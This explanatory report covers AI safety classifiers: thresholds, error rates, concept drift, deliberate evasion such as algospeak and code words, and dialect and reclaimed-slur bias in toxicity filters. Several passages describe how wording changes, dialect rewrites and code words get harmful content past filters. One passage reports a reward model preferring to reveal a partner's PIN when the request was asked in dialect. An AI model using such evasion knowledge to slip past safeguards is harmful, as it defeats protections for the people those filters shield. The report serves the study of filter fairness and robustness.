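# Telling deliberate evasion apart from ordinary language change in AI safety classifiers

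## Safety classifiers, language change and evasion

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as allowed or harmful. Social media platforms run safety classifiers on posts, and AI companies run them on people's messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. Reviewing this much text by hand would be impractical. In the Twitter audit *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a single day of public posts came to 375 million tweets.

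A classifier learns from examples that people labelled up to some date, but language keeps changing after that. Speakers coin slang and turn insults against their own group into terms of solidarity. They also use dialects that the training examples barely cover. Other people change their wording to get prohibited content past the filter. In both cases the classifier receives text unlike its training examples, and the company running it has to decide whether the writer is trying to evade the filter. A company that mistakes slang for evasion silences people who have done nothing wrong, and one that makes the opposite mistake leaves threats and abuse up.

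### From text to score to flag

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer documentation for a free filter, describes a common design. For each of thirteen categories of harm, including harassment, hate, self-harm and violence, the filter returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag. In the documentation's example, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not. The score is the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category, so 0.86 means the still is very probably violent but does not measure how violent it is. A classifier's threshold is the score above which it flags a message.

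Many newer filters are guard models: safety classifiers built from a language model, which judge text against a list of harm categories or a written policy. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes one that receives a text together with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text promotes violence. The software then ignores every possible next word except "yes" and "no" and takes the model's raw scores for those two, z_yes and z_no. The safety score is

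s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

and the threshold is 0.5, the point at which "yes" becomes likelier than "no". Some filters have more than two outcomes. The one in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), built for Bangla, refuses a request whose unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends it for review if the classifier is too uncertain about the label, and otherwise lets it through. Its developers keep a second setting of 0.35 for operators who would rather catch more.

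In a chatbot, an input filter reads what users send and an output filter reads what the AI system replies. Input filters often target attempts to get round the rules, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety. The two filters need different settings. OpenAI warns developers using its models that a polite refusal can set off an output filter just because it discusses the harmful subject. The filter in *PGuard* (2026) has separate thresholds for queries and responses, and it can pass flagged content to a slower, more careful checker. Developers must also decide what happens after a flag, such as removal, human review, or an answer from a weaker model.

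### Two kinds of error

The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that a filter flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful messages that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold for flagging a message reduces the miss rate but increases the false positive rate, and raising it does the reverse.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its cybersecurity classifiers to fire on some requests that it knew were probably harmless, a band it called a "safety margin". For biology, it at first blocked almost every question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that two months later, staff had rewritten the rules behind the classifier's training data and retrained it. In the company's tests, diversions of biology requests to a weaker model fell by about 85%, and the classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use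 research. Moving the threshold could only have reduced false alarms by letting more harmful requests through, but retraining can improve on that trade-off, at least where the old classifier was crude.

Filters in use and under test vary widely in how much harmful content they miss and how much harmless content they flag. Among the guard models tested on the benchmark in *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, though some items lay outside the harms those models were built to cover. General-purpose language models wrongly flagged about a third of the benchmark's harmless items on average, more than the dedicated guard models did. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that the social network Bluesky had a cautious system, in which about 84% of the labelled posts were harmful but only 22% of the harmful posts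 in a random sample were labelled. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found the opposite problem in one model, which flagged 55.1% of a set of random posts when its instructions included certain examples, while human annotators flagged 2.4%.

A threshold also doesn't carry over safely from one set of messages to another. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) found that harmful requests from one standard test set scored far higher on average than unsafe requests from another, so a threshold that looks excellent on the first may catch a smaller share of the unsafe requests in the second.

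### Why most flags can be wrong

Because harmful messages are rare, even a filter with a low false positive rate can flag more harmless messages than harmful ones. In a hypothetical example, a platform receives a million messages, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it flags 900 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
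|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All messages | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are right, or about 8%. In general, if b is the harmful share of messages, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Because b is so small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. For half the flags to be correct at the same miss rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

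Now suppose that the filter is less accurate on one dialect and has a false positive rate of 2% there. If a tenth of the messages are in that dialect, and they are harmful no more often than the rest, its speakers receive 1,998 wrong flags instead of 999. About 4% of the flags on their messages are correct. This extra risk of a flag, which comes from a dialect's grammar or vocabulary and not from the content, is a dialect penalty. An engineer who watches the platform's overall figures would see little sign of it, because the false positive rate across all million messages only rises from 1% to 1.1%.

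The invented harmful share is realistic. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the outputs of its model GPT-5.4 Thinking would comply with its harassment policy, so about one in 2,000 would not. On Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violently hateful, averaged over eight languages. They tested the best available classifier for each language and found no threshold at which most flags were right and most hateful tweets were caught. Offensive tweets that did not target a protected group made up 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by hate score. The scores were still good for ranking, since about half of all hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2%. But by the arithmetic above, fewer than one in twenty tweets in that band would be hateful, which is why Tonneau and colleagues recommend that human reviewers make the decisions.

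### Concept drift

Each of these figures measures a filter at one moment, but filters stay in service for years. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports evaluations from the model's release in September 2024, and the company was still offering the model in June 2026.

Concept drift is change over time in the messages a classifier receives, or in what they mean, that can make its training out of date. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, a review of more than 130 publications, give the formal definition. Let X be a message and y the label it deserves. Their joint probability splits into two factors:

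P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X)

P(X) is how often a given kind of message arrives, and P(y | X) is how likely a label is, given the message. Drift occurs when their product, the joint probability P(X, y), changes from one time to the next. A change in either factor can cause drift.

When only P(X) changes, the mix of messages changes but the correct label for each message stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a car detector trained only on photographs of sunny days. Cars in snow are still cars, but the training data included none. A new slang word for "tired" puts a safety classifier in the same position, because complaints about tiredness are as harmless as before but the word was not in the classifier's training data.

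When P(y | X) changes, the same words need a different label. Suppose a hostile group starts using the name of a breakfast cereal for an ethnic minority. A sentence expressing contempt for the cereal, harmless last year, may now be abuse. Conversely, an insult can become harmless when its targets adopt it as a term of pride. Lu and colleagues note that the two factors often change together. This must be very common in language, since a word that gains a new sense usually also appears more often.

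The statistics do not show what caused such a shift. Barboza and colleagues stress that drifts with different causes can look the same in the data yet need different responses. In one of their examples, doctors give a treatment mainly to the sickest patients. If patients in general become sicker, the link between treatment and recovery changes, although the treatment works exactly as before. Similarly, when outsiders pick up an expression from a hostile forum, the harmful share of the messages containing it falls, even though the forum's members still mean the same thing by it.

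### The three marks of adversarial drift

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, put the cause into the definition. They work on computer security, and they object that most methods treat drift as a benign change which an update will fix. Adversarial drift, in the sense used here, is change made by people with harmful aims in order to get past a particular classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic give it three marks:

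1. Only the malicious class changes. Legitimate messages stay as they were.
2. The change depends on the deployed classifier, because the adversary learns how that classifier behaves before trying to evade it. A different classifier would have provoked a different change.
3. The change aims to defeat that classifier, so it matters only if the classifier's performance drops.

They go on to build a detection method around these marks.

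The marks fit malware better than they fit conversation. Malware writers and ordinary software companies don't casually pick up each other's style, but harmless users of a social platform may adopt a spelling that somebody else invented for evasion. Legitimate messages then change too, so the first mark is missing even though evasion is going on. Sethi and Kantardzic also discuss attackers who imitate legitimate samples so closely that the two classes overlap, after which retraining on the same features no longer helps. An ordinary word used as a code word creates this overlap because it has an innocent public meaning and a second meaning known to a group. To tell which meaning is intended, a moderator needs other evidence, such as the rest of the conversation.

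### Two questions for sorting the cases

Most people who change their wording are not adversaries, so the three marks are too narrow to sort the cases in later sections. Those cases are sorted in a grid based on two questions: did the filter cause the change, and is the purpose harmful? The grid is original to this report.

| | Harmless purpose | Harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **The filter did not cause the change** | Teenagers coin a word for a dull party. | A hate group coins a code word so that bystanders will not understand it. |
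| **The filter caused the change** | A bereaved woman writes "unalive" because she fears that a filter will remove a post with the word "suicide". | A fraudster rewords an advertisement after a filter has blocked it. |

Both examples in the upper row are organic drift, language change that arises from speakers' own purposes and not from the filter. The bereaved woman's post is benign avoidance, in which someone with nothing prohibited to say rewords a message to get past a filter. The fraudster's advertisement is adversarial drift.

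Algospeak consists of substitute words and spellings that people use because they believe automated moderation will penalize the plain ones. It can fall on either side of the lower row. Its users' belief is enough to place it in that row, even though the filter may never have penalized the plain word. Adversarial drift in Sethi and Kantardzic's strict sense requires more than belief, because their adversary has studied a real classifier.

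*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "performative" drift, which a deployed model's own predictions cause, from "intrinsic" drift, which has other sources. Ordinary drift detectors respond to both alike. In the paper's test, the system labels incoming data in an arbitrary checkerboard pattern for a set period, then reverses the pattern, and the researchers check whether the data become denser or sparser in response. The test worked well on simulated data, with false alarms in at most 20% of runs. A safety team could hardly run it on live messages, because the team would have to let harmful ones through on purpose. Evidence about cause will usually have to come from other sources, such as the date a word appeared or its users' explanations of why they chose it.

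Unfamiliar wording does not settle either question. All four examples in the grid would look new to a classifier whose training ended before they appeared. Novelty measures how far a message is from the training examples, and a gap in those examples can produce it just as easily as a change in the language. Even a centuries-old dialect can look new if the training examples left it out. Familiar wording is not a reliable guide either. *Safety-Flag* includes a sentence, written in everyday words, that would bar disabled children from public schools, and one of the models tested did not flag it. On the same benchmark, a harmless remark in which someone described themselves was flagged.

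The grid therefore sorts individual uses of a word rather than the word itself. "Unalive" can appear on the same day in a mourner's post and in a message urging someone towards self-harm, so a filter that learns one label for the word will get one of them wrong.

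## African American English and toxicity labels

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Many Black Americans speak it, and so do some people who are not Black. Speakers can leave out "is" ("he at home") and use "be" for something that happens regularly ("he be driving"). When a filter flags such sentences as toxic, it does so because its training examples misrepresented the dialect or left it out, not because the language has changed or anyone is trying to get past the filter.

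Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's parent company Alphabet, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although speakers of African American English understand both as harmless. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) use this example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, where they trace the higher toxicity scores for the dialect to the labels that classifiers learn from.

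### How the labels came to follow the dialect

In the late 2010s, many researchers trained hate-speech classifiers on the same few public collections of tweets. For one collection, researchers searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate-speech vocabulary, and paid crowdworkers to label about 25,000 of the results as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The crowdworkers labeled 77% of the tweets offensive.

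Sap and colleagues ran these tweets through a dialect detector, a model that uses a tweet's words to estimate how likely it is to be in African American English. Other researchers had built the detector by matching about 60 million tweets with census data on the places they came from. The estimate correlated with the "offensive" label at r = 0.42. In a second collection, of about 100,000 tweets, it correlated with the "abusive" label at r = 0.35. The correlation with the hate speech label was weaker, at 0.14 in the second collection and slightly negative in the first.

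The keyword search used to collect the tweets explains part of the pattern. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) point out that some Hatebase terms common in African American English also appear on Twitter more often than the other terms, so searching for Hatebase terms collects a disproportionate amount of the dialect. One of these terms is a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves. But no single word accounts for the pattern, since almost every correlation held when Sap and colleagues removed the tweets containing each word in turn. The exception was the 0.14 correlation for hate speech, which fell to 0.05 without the reclaimed slur.

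A correlation does not prove that the labels were wrong, since the dialect tweets may really have been ruder. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they gave 1,351 tweets to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, with five workers per tweet in each of three conditions. Workers saw the tweet alone in the first condition, with the dialect that the detector had assigned to it in the second, and with a note on the author's likely race in the third. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

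| What workers saw | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the falls were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. So some of the offence depended on what annotators knew about the writer, though it is hard to say how much. The extra instructions for the second and third groups also told workers that certain words are harmless in the dialect, which nearly gave them the answer for tweets with those words. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that informed annotators are more lenient. They are probably also more accurate, but the experiment could not establish this because it had no independent standard for which tweets were offensive.

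### From labels to classifiers

Sap and colleagues next trained a classifier on each collection. Among African American English tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3% as offensive. The rate was 9.0% for white-aligned English, which is wording that the detector associates with white neighbourhoods. The second classifier's false positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% for African American English and 4.5% for white-aligned English.

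Overall accuracy did not reveal this. The first classifier was more accurate on the dialect (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), presumably because annotators had labeled most of the dialect tweets offensive and the classifier did too. The 46.3% may be too low, because a harmless tweet that both the annotators and the classifier labeled offensive counts as a correct flag.

The pattern also appeared in a separate collection of tweets whose authors had stated their race in a survey, so the result does not depend on the dialect detector. The first classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive when its author was Black as when its author was white.

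Davidson and colleagues extended the test to five collections. For each one, they trained a simple classifier on its words and short phrases, then ran the classifier on samples from two large sets of tweets. The users in one set mostly wrote black-aligned English, and those in the other mostly wrote white-aligned English. The table shows the harm category with the widest relative gap for each collection.

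| Source of the training tweets | Annotators | Category | Flagged, black-aligned | Flagged, white-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 search terms | The researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Same search, partly the same tweets | Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Hatebase terms | Crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Ten search terms | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
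| Random sample plus Hatebase terms | Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

These rates include both correct and incorrect flags, because nobody had labelled the test tweets for abuse. Black-aligned tweets might contain more of the words that the classifiers had learned to flag. To check this, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that shared a given word. Among tweets with the reclaimed slur, most gaps shrank, and two classifiers labelled white-aligned tweets as hate speech slightly more often than black-aligned ones. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, the classifier in the last row still labelled black-aligned tweets as hate speech 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones. Vocabulary therefore explains part of the gap but probably not all of it.

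The activists' labels also led to a wide gap, so commitment to anti-racism did not prevent the problem. To find out what does make a difference, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and another 173 to rate 571 posts, and surveyed both groups on their beliefs. In the first group, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist (r = −0.57). They were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist, but only slightly (r = 0.09). Based on the squared correlations, these beliefs were associated with about a third of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts and less than 1% of the variation for the dialect posts.

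Black and white raters in that group did not differ detectably in how offensive they found the dialect posts. In the second group, whose posts could include swearing and slurs, conservative raters found the dialect posts somewhat more offensive and more racist. The effect was largest for posts containing the reclaimed slur. Screening out annotators with racist beliefs would therefore do far more to catch anti-Black abuse than to reduce the dialect penalty, and hiring Black annotators might not reduce that penalty either.

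### Image-generator filters in 2026

The classifiers in those studies were small and are now old. In August 2026, Kim, Choi and Kim published *Not Safe for All*, an audit of the safety systems around image generators. They started with 4,616 prompts in standard American English: 2,216 requests for harmful images in 14 categories and 2,400 harmless requests based on photo captions. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each prompt in five dialects, which produced 23,080 dialect prompts. To check that the rewrites kept the original meaning, they had a second model translate them back into standard English. OpenAI's moderation filter classified the original and the back-translation the same way in 98.9% of cases.

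Kim and colleagues tested three filters that read the prompt: NSFW-T, an open-source classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a numerical representation of the prompt with those of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's filter. The table gives their false positive rates on the harmless prompts and miss rates on the harmful ones, in per cent.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T, false positives | NSFW-T, misses | LatentGuard, false positives | LatentGuard, misses | OpenAI, false positives | OpenAI, misses |
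|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 | 28.4 | 3.8 | 62.7 | 0.2 | 70.0 |
| African American | 32.4 | 11.9 | 8.1 | 47.6 | 0.1 | 73.1 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 23.9 | 2.8 | 54.8 | 0.2 | 71.8 |
| Singaporean | 21.3 | 25.9 | 8.6 | 58.1 | 0.3 | 71.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 30.6 | 1.3 | 65.4 | 0.2 | 70.2 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 | 26.8 | 6.5 | 58.3 | 0.2 | 74.6 |

NSFW-T's false positive rate doubled for African American English and nearly tripled for Chicano English, but halved for Jamaican English. LatentGuard's false positive rate also doubled for African American English. It caught more of the harmful prompts in four of the five dialects than in standard English, which Kim and colleagues count as over-flagging, but catching harmful prompts is a filter's job, so the false positives are the clearer fault. OpenAI's filter treated harmless prompts alike in all six varieties, but it missed more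 harmful prompts in dialect than in standard English, where it already missed 70%.

A filter might react this way to any unfamiliar text. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until their numerical representations had moved as far from the originals as those of the dialect versions had. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point, so it was reacting to something in the dialects themselves. Typos raised LatentGuard's false positive rate by 3.1 points, compared with 4.3 for African American English, so unfamiliarity could explain most of that rise. It could explain less of the rise in harmful prompts missed by OpenAI's filter, which was 1.2 points with typos and 3.1 with African American English.

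The audit also covered two safeguards that work inside the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety signal to the encoded prompt, spoiled about 20% of the pictures from harmless standard prompts and 40% to 50% of those from harmless dialect prompts. Spoilage was judged by how much worse the pictures matched the request. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the picture away from harmful content as it forms, spoiled fewer than 1% of harmless pictures in every variety. Its similar results across varieties may be partly due to intervening less. According to one of the two image classifiers used in the evaluation, 54% to 66% of the harmful pictures from dialect prompts were still harmful with Safe Latent Diffusion on, compared with 5% to 15% with PromptGuard. Without any safeguard, the generator's pictures were about equally harmful across varieties, so the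 penalty for dialect prompts arises where the system processes text.

To find the cause, Kim and colleagues retrained the type of model behind NSFW-T on their own prompts, keeping the size of the training set fixed and varying only the share in dialect. When they trained the model only on standard English, its false positive rates on dialect and standard prompts differed by 11.5 points on average. Training on equal shares of all six varieties eliminated the gap. With only 1% of the training prompts in dialect, or about 40 prompts, the gap was 0.1 points. With 0.5% it was 5.2 points, and drawing each training batch evenly from all the groups cut that to 3.0. A more elaborate method that concentrates on the group with the worst results brought it to 2.9, which is no real improvement over even sampling given how much the results varied between runs.

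Kim and colleagues call balanced data practically infeasible for marginalised dialects, but their figures suggest that a small supplement could provide most of the benefit. This is less clear for real messages, because the same language model wrote the dialect in both the training and test prompts, and no native speaker checked it. The harmless prompts also came from a different source than the harmful ones, so the two may have been easy to tell apart by style.

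### Pretraining filters, reward models and guard models

Language models, and the guard models built from them, learn from text that contains little African American English. Before training a language model, developers filter web text to remove pages that look toxic or poorly written. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 such filters in *Data Caricatures* and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English. By their document counts, a cruder filter, the list of banned words used to build the web collection C4, removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a dialect detector had classified as African American English. The detector classified at most 0.18% of documents as African American English in any collection they examined.

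Those counts are rough because the detector does badly on web pages. Native speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the sampled documents to which the detector gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave more than 90%. Many of the documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

At a later stage, developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, which imitates human judgments of which answer is better. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on a standard test and on a version rewritten in African American English by software rules. On the rewritten items, the models chose the answer people had preferred 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17. The models also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English, even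 when the question was in African American English.

The result was different for pairs of human-written texts, where six models favoured mainstream English and nine favoured the dialect, many by tiny margins. The models' bias against the dialect may therefore be partly a response to artificial-sounding rewrites. But *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which takes its dialect examples from real tweets, found that all six language models it tested favoured standard English even when the user wrote in dialect.

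The evidence for guard models is less direct. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) tested Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard on web sentences that mention people's gender or origin, but did not test dialect. All three flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. Two of them agreed moderately well with a blocklist of sexual vocabulary, which suggests that newer filters can still depend heavily on individual words. In a sample of 500 sentences, the two annotators would have kept 91% of what the guard models flagged. This figure does not estimate the error rate in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

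### Testing the remedies

In 2019, Sap and colleagues proposed telling annotators which dialect they are reading. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, warns that this information can sometimes reinforce annotators' prejudices. The survey also describes how researchers corrected labels automatically by using the language model GPT-3 to rewrite dialect tweets in white-aligned English. This method relies on the rewrite keeping the tone of the original. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) proposes adversarial training, without changing the labels. The training discourages a classifier from using information that reveals the dialect, even if the labels are biased.

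Adding dialect examples works only if their labels are right. In Kim and colleagues' retraining test, the labels were almost certain to be right because each dialect prompt kept the label of the standard prompt it came from. The Hatebase collection, by contrast, already contained a disproportionate amount of African American English, most of it labeled "offensive", and adding more tweets with labels like those would have strengthened the false association. A developer with a collection like that needs harmless dialect examples labeled as harmless, and probably needs speakers of the dialect to identify them.

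A company could instead leave the classifier as it is and set a separate threshold for each dialect. For a dialect d, it would choose the threshold t_d so that

P(score > t_d | harmless message in dialect d) = f

with the same false positive rate f for every dialect. The audit table suggests where this would help. For African American English, NSFW-T's false positives rose and its misses fell, much as if someone had lowered the threshold, so a higher one could undo much of the damage. For Chicano English, false positives nearly tripled while misses fell by only 4.5 points. A threshold high enough to bring the false positives back to 15.6% would probably let through more harmful prompts than the filter misses in standard English.

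Separate thresholds also require running a dialect detector on every message, and the web-page results show how unreliable a detector can be on text unlike its training data. Many people switch between dialects, sometimes within a message. A writer who knew about the more lenient threshold could also imitate the dialect to benefit from it.

Leniency can also harm the dialect's own speakers, because if a company raises the threshold for their messages, more of the abuse they receive from other speakers of the dialect stays up. Some systems already protect dialect speakers less. OpenAI's filter missed more harmful prompts in four of the five dialects by a statistically significant margin, and Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared Bavarian with standard German. One of Mire and colleagues' reward models preferred a refusal when a user asked for a partner's phone PIN in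 standard English, but preferred an answer that revealed the PIN when the question left out "is".

Haq and Saldías (2026) found something similar in *Dialect vs Demographics*, a study of two open-weight chat models. The models refused less often when the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English, and their answers were more negative in tone, particularly on politics and religion. They refused more often when a user wrote in standard English and said he was Black. The tasks came from a collection of Wikipedia sentences, so many of the extra answers were probably harmless and useful. But people can also write harmful requests in dialect, so dialect isn't evidence of whether a request is harmful.

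This objection applies most strongly to separate thresholds, but also to any relabelling that excuses real abuse along with harmless speech. It applies less to retraining on well-labelled dialect examples, which can reduce both false positives and missed abuse. In Kim and colleagues' test, balanced training closed the gap in false positives, and the model's detection rates for harmful prompts in dialect and in standard English stayed within 0.1 points of each other.

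## Reclaimed slurs, from Perspective API to language-model moderators

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the insulted group use among themselves for solidarity or pride. New slang causes trouble for a filter because it is missing from the training examples, but a reclaimed slur appears in them many times, mostly as abuse. Whether a particular use is abusive depends on who is speaking to whom.

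The philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, people use a slur to express dignity in belonging to the group it targets, and the word becomes an acceptable name for the group, as "queer" has. In insular reclamation, people use the slur among themselves as a sign of camaraderie, but it remains unacceptable as a name for the group, as the n-word has.

Both kinds are organic drift with a harmless purpose, but insular reclamation is harder for a filter to handle. Once pride reclamation is complete, the word has a new label that holds for nearly everyone, and a developer can retrain the filter on recent posts. Insular reclamation leaves the word with two labels at once. Suppose people post the same short sentence containing a slur 100 times, 70 times to friends in the group and 30 times to abuse a stranger. A filter that reads only the sentence must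 give all 100 posts the same score, so it either flags 70 harmless posts or misses 30 abusive ones. Retraining cannot change that unless the filter also receives information about the speaker or the conversation. However, most real posts contain some clues to how the word is meant, such as a laughing emoji or a second insult.

### Perspective and the drag queens

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free service for websites. It scores comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as threat and identity attack. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Hartmann and colleagues also found 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used its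 scores to remove toxic text from language models' training data in 29 of these papers and to evaluate language models in 61, so its errors have affected much more than comment sections.

Jigsaw defines toxicity as rudeness or disrespect that will probably drive people out of a discussion. Joking insults between friends are rude but drive nobody away, so they meet only half of the definition. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it meets either half. Friendly rudeness may therefore have been labeled toxic in the training data. Perspective also scores the text alone, without information about the author, the person addressed or the earlier messages.

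*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) used Perspective to compare tweets by prominent American drag queens with tweets by white nationalists. Perspective rated a considerable number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than the white nationalists'. Linguists call the drag queens' style of joking "mock impoliteness". The paper draws on research suggesting that LGBTQ people use it to cope with hostility, so a filter that removes it would take away something that protects them.

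The comparison is slightly unfair because Perspective measures rudeness, and a courteous argument for racial segregation may contain no rude words. Still, a site that used the toxicity score to find hate would rank these two groups in the wrong order. HateCheck, a suite of short test cases, revealed the same weakness with reclaimed slurs.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, citing advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw is not directly helping users move to another system. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, recommend general language models as a replacement.

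### Disagreement within the communities

Before anyone can say that a filter gets reclaimed slurs wrong, someone has to decide the right answer, and the obvious people to ask are members of the group the slur targets. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (April 2026), Chance, Pattichis and colleagues asked group members to judge 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three words: the n-word, the b-word (a sexist insult for women) and the f-word (here, a slur for gay men).

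The 21 annotators came from networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and six or nine of them judged each word. They answered seven questions about each post. One was which kind of reclamation it contained, if any, assuming the author belonged to the group. Another was whether the use was derogatory, with no assumption about the author. Two more were whether a filter should report the post as hate speech if the author was a member of the group, and whether it should if the author was an outsider.

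Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how often pairs of annotators disagreed about the same post, and D_e is how often they would disagree if someone shuffled all the answers among the posts. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that. Researchers regard 0.8 as high. Overall, alpha was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. On a yes-or-no question with equal numbers of each answer, pairs would disagree 50% of the time by chance, and an alpha of 0.06 would mean they disagreed 47% of the time.

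| Question | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which kind of reclamation, if any? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Report it, if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it, if the author is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The alpha of −0.06 may be partly an artifact of the measure. If almost everyone thinks that an outsider's use of the n-word should be reported, chance agreement is close to 100%, and a few stray answers can push alpha below zero. The low figures for reclamation are harder to explain this way. Even with the two kinds of reclamation merged into one label, all the annotators for a word agreed on only 11% to 13% of posts.

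Six people are too few to represent Black social media users, and Chance and colleagues did not seek a representative group. They chose people who already knew the research field and gave them no training, so a different 21 people might have produced quite different values of alpha. But a few people are enough to show that members of a group can disagree, and these people disagreed a great deal.

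Some of the disagreement came from missing information. One reader thought a tweet joking about people who "want a lemonade moment" referred to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Knowing more about the post would not have resolved other differences. A trans interviewee did not use the f-word because they felt that gay men had reclaimed it and saw themselves as an outsider to it. One of the two people interviewed about the n-word heard more malice in the form ending in "-er" than in the one ending in "-a".

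Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective's identity-attack score for each post with the share of annotators who would report it, and averaged the gap. For the n-word, the gap was 0.14 when annotators assumed the author was an outsider and 0.42 when they assumed the author was Black. Perspective scored every post with the n-word at 0.40 or higher. Its scores were therefore fairly close to annotators' judgments of posts by outsiders, but badly overstated how many Black annotators would report the same words from a Black author. For the f-word, the gap was about 0.3 in both cases, and for the b-word it was slightly smaller for authors in the group (0.18) than for outsiders (0.22).

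The size of any one gap is hard to interpret, because a Perspective score of 0.4 does not mean that 40% of people would object. The contrast between 0.14 and 0.42 is more reliable, because both calculations used the same Perspective scores and only the annotators' answers differed.

Some of the widest gaps involved posts that were plainly harmless. In one, the writer used the short form of the f-word, which is British slang for a cigarette, to talk about smoking 20 of them. In another, a woman described herself with the b-word and said she loved it. Perspective also erred in the other direction, giving a low score to a reply that used the b-word to tell someone they had never played sports. Most annotators would have reported that reply if it came from an outsider.

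### Queer slang that contains no slur

Filters misread more than slurs in these communities. For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 sentences from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles that together contained more than 500 queer slang terms. Annotators judged every sentence harmless. The researchers then ran two small toxicity classifiers on the sentences at a threshold of 0.5. The false positive rate was 7.81% for the classifier that the developers of the Dolma text collection use to screen training data for language models, and 31.16% for a version of HateBERT.

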